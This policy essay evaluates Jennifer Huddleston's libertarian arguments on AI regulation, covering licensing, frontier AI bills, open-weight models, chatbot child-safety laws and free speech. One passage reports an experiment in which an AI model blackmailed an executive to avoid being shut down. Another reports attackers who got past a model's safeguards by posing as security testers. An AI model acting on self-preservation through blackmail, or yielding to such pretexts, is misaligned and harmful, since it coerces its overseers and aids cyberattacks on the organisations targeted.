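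Delay could cost the start-up much more, since a product built on a model is worthless while the developer is waiting to release it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that an audit requirement it found in New York's bill could slow releases by "developers of all sizes" because qualified auditors are scarce. That worry now applies better to Illinois. The leading developers have kept releasing models in the United States under SB 53, which is slight evidence against the fear of nationwide withdrawal, since a disclosure law is relatively easy to comply with.

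Critics of SB 53 tend to object more to states regulating models at all than to the law's particular duties. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, Day (2025) welcomed the aim of protecting people from harmful uses but worried about each state making its own rules for models. Libertarians are divided, and the Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine *Reason*, has taken a favourable view of SB 53. Huddleston does not appear to have published an assessment of the law.

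### Her case against licensing

Huddleston's strongest language is about licences. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of high-risk models to get a government licence, probably from a new independent agency. She replied within days in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023), calling licences a particularly "cronyistic" political tool.

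She argues that getting a licence costs money and that officials have discretion over the terms. A large company can pay lawyers and spend years in meetings to win good terms, and it can help design the requirements so that rivals struggle to meet them. She found it telling that OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing, and ironic that senators who complain about concentration in the technology industry would build a "moat" around its leaders. She added that some start-ups would sell themselves to a larger company rather than face the process alone.

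The article gives no example of a licence that worked out this way, but some exist. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines from 1938, admitted no new major carrier in forty years. But the board was judging whether the market needed another airline, and incumbents could always argue that it did not. A safety licence depends on whether the product is dangerous, which gives incumbents fewer grounds for opposing a newcomer. Safety licensing doesn't guarantee competition, though. Federal officials certify the design of every airliner, and two manufacturers make most of the large ones. Drugs also need approval before sale, and small drug companies often sell themselves to large ones that can pay for the trials, as Huddleston would predict, but investors keep founding new companies.

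OpenAI and Microsoft's support for licensing is ambiguous evidence, because a company would ask for licensing whether it wanted to keep rivals out or thought its products might be dangerous.

She objects to a new agency because AI is used nearly everywhere, so an AI regulator "could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy". This is a good reason not to give one agency authority over everything called AI, but it is a weaker objection to an agency that may only test the most capable models for a few specified dangers. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a broader plan than that in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. They also wanted companies to tell people when AI had made a decision about them and to offer human review. Her article does not discuss these last two proposals, which would regulate how AI is used and need no licence.

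She also argued that licensing would copy Europe, where innovators must "come to regulators first", and pointed to the absence of European companies among the largest internet firms. But the European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 forbids member states to require prior authorisation for online services, so a general licensing requirement does not explain what held European companies back.

The article does not mention the EU AI Act, which was still being negotiated at the time, and Huddleston does not appear to have analysed it in detail elsewhere. The act would only partly support her case. It requires checks before certain high-risk systems go on sale, though makers may carry out many of these checks themselves. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a licence before release.

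### The case for licensing, and the bills of late 2026

The usual argument for requiring approval in advance is that some harms are too large to compensate afterwards. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most 1 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to be careful. Governments require approval for new medicines and aircraft partly for this reason. Whether AI should be treated the same way depends on how likely it is to cause catastrophic harm, which Huddleston disputes.

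Many advocates want binding rules but not necessarily licences. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent evaluation of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Their letter directly challenges Huddleston's alternative, which relies heavily on voluntary standards.

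*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial frontier AI bills now before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the one Huddleston would presumably dislike most, since it would create a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.
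- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who had published an outline in November in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.
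- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July version, lists a published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit for large developers.

Three months before introducing the bill, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He was also glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", the same thing that had made Huddleston suspicious in 2023.

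All three bills deal with advanced models, so her fear of a regulator with authority over even spellcheckers carries less weight here than against a general AI agency. Her worry about regulatory capture remains serious, because very few people understand frontier models well, many of them work for the developers, and government evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers harms that involve no bad actor, which her approach tends to miss.

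Huddleston has said that preemption should come with a light federal framework. The three bills would impose strict federal rules and leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could need federal approval and still have to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Biden's order and the limits of delegation

Huddleston also told a House subcommittee, in March 2024 testimony on President Biden's AI order, that even people who liked the policy should object to a president imposing it without Congress. She rejected the excuse that Congress was ignoring AI, because members had introduced numerous bills and almost every committee seemed to have held a hearing.

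Her main legal complaint was that Biden's AI order used the Defense Production Act without a national security crisis. She said it made developers submit to "government run" red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In fact, it told developers of the largest models to report the results of their own red-team tests. It relied on the act's power to collect information from industry, which the Commerce Department also uses for routine surveys of defence suppliers. The order was less drastic than she suggested, but it still stretched an old statute to cover a subject Congress had not legislated on.

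She warned that Congress finds it hard to take back authority once a president has claimed it, and that nobody should assume only presidents they agree with will use it. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending that claim of authority after about fifteen months (Center Forward, *Navigating a National Patchwork*, 2026).

Her second prediction has held up better. In 2026 Trump's White House ordered a voluntary programme to test frontier models for hacking ability before release, and officials discussed mandatory licensing like that for drugs, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June the administration turned to export controls because of the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December, Hashim and colleagues report, the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. They say the MONITOR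 Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, Huddleston may have to choose between the licensing she opposes, which under Schiff's bill would at least come from Congress with limits written into law, and similar control through executive pressure.

Huddleston offers the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) as a model of narrow delegation. It lets the FTC police the collection of personal data from children under 13, mainly by requiring parental consent, but doesn't let it regulate data in general. An equivalent for AI might let an agency set testing rules for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, without giving it power over hiring software or chatbots.

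COPPA also shows why it is hard to keep an agency's powers narrow while avoiding the static rules she criticises. Congress wrote the law before smartphones existed, and the FTC kept it useful by extending its definition of personal information to cover photographs, location data and the identifiers that track a device. It could do so only because Congress had left it some discretion. A frontier-model law with a fixed threshold would go out of date in the way she describes, but letting an agency revise the threshold would give officials more of the discretion she distrusts.

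## How does she answer warnings about catastrophe, child safety and speech?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he publicly warned that developers of advanced AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent, Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

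Huddleston published her reply, "No, AI Is Not About to End the World", on 14 September. She argued that there are better answers to these concerns than "shutting down innovation", and that these answers balance the risks while letting the technology progress. This policy claim is separate from the claim about probability in her title, since someone could think extinction very unlikely and still want strict rules, or think it fairly likely and doubt that any government could stop AI.

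### Is AI only a tool?

For years, Huddleston has described AI as a tool. She made that case in an op-ed while working at NetChoice, which announced it in *AI Is a Tool, Not a Villain*. In an interview with Human Progress, *Digital Technology and the Regulatory State*, she again used everyday software such as map apps to show how ordinary AI is. On this view, the danger comes mainly from people who misuse AI.

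Extinction warnings are usually about systems that pursue a goal over many steps, when that goal differs slightly from the one their makers intended. Map apps are a different kind of system, so their good record is little evidence about this risk.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend something like the tool view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. They also expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because people adopt new technology slowly even when the underlying methods improve quickly. Slow adoption would give Huddleston's preferred remedies time to work, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since a hacker can use AI against hospitals that haven't adopted it.

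Four days before Huddleston's article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published one with a very similar title, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He dismissed extinction by 2030 as fantasy but wrote that AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real. He thought Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but considered some of Coxon's other claims speculative. The warnings are better evidence of what people in the laboratories believe than of what will happen.

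### Does the evidence meet her standard?

Most of the laboratories' own evidence concerns harms well short of extinction. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use, and those models are now old. But the experiment shows that a model took a harmful action nobody asked for, a possibility that the view of AI as a tool leaves out.

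A second case involved real attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers got round its safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers.

Anthropic issued its most recent warning in late September 2026, about a model from a Chinese rival, Z.ai. It argued that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

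None of this shows that a catastrophe is "certain or highly likely", the test Huddleston proposed in 2023. Even Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance is too low to meet it. The hacking cases fit her approach better, because breaking into computers is already a crime and she named cybersecurity in June 2026 as an area that may need its own rules. But prosecution is a poor remedy when the hackers work for a foreign government.

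The test is hard to defend for a harm that nobody can undo. If Hubinger's estimate is a thousand times too high, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that is still about 800,000 expected deaths, roughly twice the number of Americans who die on the roads in a decade. Governments regulate cars without first showing that any particular car is highly likely to kill someone. Huddleston's approach also depends on learning from harm and then correcting the law, which nobody could do after an extinction.

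Her best reply is that this arithmetic could justify banning almost anything. Anyone can imagine a disaster, attach a small probability to it and demand a ban without counting the medicines that the ban would delay. In her 2023 comments, Huddleston complained that regulators already tend to imply "potential harm until proven otherwise".

That is a good objection to banning AI based on a guess, but a weak one to mild precautions. Adam Thierer, writing on the Technology Liberation Front blog, sets a similarly high bar, requiring a risk to be highly probable, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic, but he applies it to outright bans. Huddleston applies hers to regulation that comes before any harm, which includes much milder measures. It would make more sense to set a higher bar for more restrictive rules. A one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster might justify requiring a developer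 to test a model for dangerous abilities, but not banning the model.

### Open models

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. People can run open-weight models on their own computers and retrain them. They can use a closed model such as Claude only through its developer's service.

*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which Huddleston published in November 2026, argues that a policy preventing the development of competitive open models in the United States would make the American industry less competitive globally. This fits her earlier criticism of licences as a "moat" around the largest companies, since a start-up can build on a free model without a rival's permission. *Media Monitor* reports a related argument from Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest reason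 to favour open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

Others share Huddleston's worry about competitiveness. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open models to the open-source software that American companies and the military already rely on. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, so both companies have money at stake in this dispute.

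Open models pose a security problem because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Anthropic can screen requests to Claude and shut down a hacker's account, but a downloaded copy has no such filter. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text alone doesn't make a biological weapon, because an attacker also needs practical skill, materials and a laboratory. This is a fair point about biology, but it applies less to hacking, where a computer and an internet connection may be enough.

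Huddleston has a better argument in the fact that a Chinese company released GLM-5.3. An American law against open models would not have stopped that release, and would have left Americans who wanted an open model to use a foreign one. But the best closed models are still a few months ahead. If American developers published their weights, attackers would get the same abilities months earlier, and defenders would have less time to repair their systems. Congress could require tests before the release of the most capable weights and leave other open models alone.

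### Chatbots and children

The argument about children starts from actual deaths. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* names three children who died by suicide and blames chatbots that it says groomed and sexually abused them. Two of the children, Sewell Setzer, 14, and Juliana Peralta, 13, had used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. The description of grooming and sexual abuse doesn't fit the third, Adam Raine, 16. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

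These are allegations, and it is very hard to know whether a particular child would have lived without the chatbot. But the families have records of the conversations, which are more direct evidence than critics of television or video games usually had.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Hawley says "AI chatbots are killing our kids" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*). The bill would make companies verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots built to offer something like friendship or emotional support. The House version would also create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that solicit or produce sexual content (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from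 AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids' AI Use*, objected most strongly to the bill's lack of a parental consent option. Parents could not choose to let their child use a chatbot, even if the child had autism and benefited from one. Huddleston and Londoño cited a February 2026 Pew survey in which more than half of American teenagers said they used chatbots for schoolwork, and argued that children who cannot use AI will be less prepared for work and further study.

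They overstated the bill's reach when they wrote that it would keep under-18s from "any" of a group of products that included online tutors and customer support. Most accounts, including critical ones such as Reason Foundation's *The Senate's GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, describe a ban on companions and age checks for other chatbots. The line between companions and other chatbots may be blurred, though. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) points out that companions can serve as tutors or coaches, and the digital rights group EFF warns that the bill's definitions could reach search engines that use AI.

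Their privacy argument is stronger. A website cannot identify children without also checking adults, so everyone has to hand over an identity document or a face scan, and anonymous use becomes difficult. Huddleston and Londoño cite the October 2025 leak of 70,000 Discord users' IDs. They mistakenly call the contractor involved an age-verification provider, but it handled customer support, including appeals from users Discord had judged too young. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument much, since the contractor had the IDs only because of the age checks.

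Their alternative is to leave the decision to parents. This works best when parents know what their child is doing. Adam Raine's parents say they learned only after his death how much he had confided in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after they sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Huddleston could fairly cite both changes as responses to the threat of existing law, but they came after the deaths.

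In August 2026, Huddleston wrote in *AI in the Classroom* that AI is not an educational "panacea" but can be a powerful tool for students and teachers. Parental choice is harder to apply in a classroom, where a public school may choose one program for thirty children whose parents disagree.

California has tried a middle course. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' use of chatbots, because he feared it might amount to a total ban, a reason close to Huddleston's own. He signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors that they are talking to a machine. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* says that SB 243 mandates age verification, but the law's special duties towards minors apply when an operator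 knows that a user is one. A law like this avoids most of the loss of privacy that Huddleston describes, though it misses children who lie about their age.

### Would the courts strike down age checks?

Huddleston and Londoño called the GUARD Act "almost certainly" unconstitutional, relying on earlier Supreme Court decisions. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because the ban restricted adults too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children and found that the state's studies showed correlation rather than cause. Their complaint that the harms of AI are "not sufficiently proven" follows the same reasoning.

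But they did not mention *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the court voted six to three in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. The majority applied a more lenient test than the one in *Brown*, because minors have no right to see such material and the majority considered the burden on adults incidental.

After *Paxton*, "almost certainly" is too strong. The ruling would probably help a state defend age checks for sexual chatbots, but it helps much less with a chatbot that explains algebra, because minors have a right to most of what it produces. In August 2025 the Supreme Court also let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media while a lawsuit by NetChoice, Huddleston's former employer, continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Court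 has not decided which test applies to a general-purpose chatbot.

Huddleston had little success persuading the senators. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, the day after her article appeared, according to the law firm Covington. ITIF reported in late June that the full Senate had not yet voted on the bill.

She has also discussed the Kids Online Safety Act in *Ep. 137*, a Federal Newswire podcast episode about the legal and cultural problems such proposals raise. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from listed harms. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but stalled in the House. Its sponsors included a clause stating that it does not require age verification, so her objections to the GUARD Act apply to it only if platforms decide checking ages is the safest way to comply.

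### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Huddleston assumes in her First Amendment argument that the Constitution protects what a chatbot produces, or at least people's right to receive it. She made the same assumption when she objected to the Federal Trade Commission deciding which AI outputs are truthful.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives her some support. The Supreme Court said in that case that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A developer that trains a model to refuse some requests could claim that it makes similar choices. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that First Amendment protection might weaken if a company left those choices to an AI system.

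In a lawsuit brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, federal judge Anne Conway of Florida wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output, and she allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

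The Florida case raises a problem for Huddleston's claim that existing law can deal with most harms. A grieving parent sued under ordinary product liability law, but American courts have usually rejected similar claims against the makers of books, films and games because of the First Amendment. If a chatbot's words get the same protection, many of these suits will fail, and existing law will cover less than she says. She could answer that companies should be liable for a dangerous design but not for the words. That line is hard to draw for a chatbot, because its design determines what it says.

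In 2024 California banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content, including political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of politicians), for a period around elections, and required a label on parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge who had earlier called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" struck it down on First Amendment grounds. The ruling supports Huddleston's general preference for narrow rules over broad ones. It doesn't mean every deepfake law is invalid, because fraud and defamation have never had the same protection as parody. A ban on faking an official's voice to give voters the wrong election date would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge.

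Existing law has a mixed record here. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under existing rules against faked caller ID, but a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression in June 2025.

Governments can also influence what models say without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies to punish speech on the government's behalf, but may not coerce them. In the Cato Podcast's *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026), Huddleston discussed two disputes over who controls AI, one between the federal government and Anthropic and the other over New York's proposal to regulate chatbot advice. States may license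 doctors and lawyers, but anyone may publish a medical handbook. A chatbot resembles both a doctor and a handbook because it gives personal advice to millions of strangers, and the courts have not settled which rules apply.
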